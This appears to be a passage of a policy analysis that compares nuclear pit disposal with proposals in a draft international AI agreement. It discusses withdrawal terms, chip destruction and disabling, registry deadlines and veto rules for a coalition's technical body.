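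Scher and colleagues try to deal with this by requiring a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, to hand over its covered chips and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. They admit that such barriers are hard to enforce and give the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. A government that had decided to build dangerous AI would have little reason to give up its chips when it withdrew. Russia likewise kept its surplus plutonium when it withdrew from the plutonium agreement in 2025.

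The commentary also mentions storing important AI equipment in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. This looks like the better choice for chips that are switched off. It would be less practical for chips in daily use, because moving them would be costly and the host country would gain much power over their owners.

#### Whether to disable chips first

Bunn proposed filling pits with wire to make them unusable during the long wait for disposal. Chips have less need for such a step, because destroying a chip is much quicker than converting a pit and leaves no dangerous material. Destroying a tenth of the world's frontier chips in a year would mean shredding about 5,500 a day, which sounds manageable for an industrial operation. Countries that have agreed to destroy chips should usually do it promptly instead of designing an elaborate way to store them.

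Disabling makes more sense for chips that owners hope to use again. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each install switches that could permanently shut off the other's chips. Or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Both methods would slow a breakout more than a seal or a disconnected power cable would. But governments may not accept a switch that a rival could use in a crisis. Today's chips also lack secure versions of these controls, which Scher and colleagues think could take two to five years to develop.

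A simpler method is to connect chips with slow networking cables, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Owners could keep using the chips in the meantime. But a country could replace the cables far more easily than the chips, so this would mainly help inspectors notice a violation and would do little to delay one.

#### Deadlines for the backlog

The NNSA could count recently retired warheads toward its goal of dismantling older ones, because nobody recorded a warhead's retirement date when Pantex dismantled it. An AI agreement could avoid this by recording in each chip's register entry when it was withdrawn from use and when it must be destroyed, so that nobody could meet the target by destroying a different chip.

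The draft's existing deadlines also need work. The main text gives countries 120 days to gather all covered chips, but the detailed timetable allows up to two years to track down the smallest groups of chips. Officials who expect to miss the 120-day deadline have little reason to take it seriously. Scher and colleagues discuss an alternative that would be easier to enforce, with separate deadlines for large and small groups.

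#### Who may change a category

US officials can move a pit between categories without asking another government. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical body would propose changes to the rules. Its director could make some urgent changes immediately, but these would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved them.

Requiring both countries to agree should make it hard for either to loosen the rules alone. But each could also veto the technical body's decisions, so it could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips. A better rule might keep the veto for decisions that return chips to use, and let inspectors order a temporary shutdown that the owner's government could not cancel.
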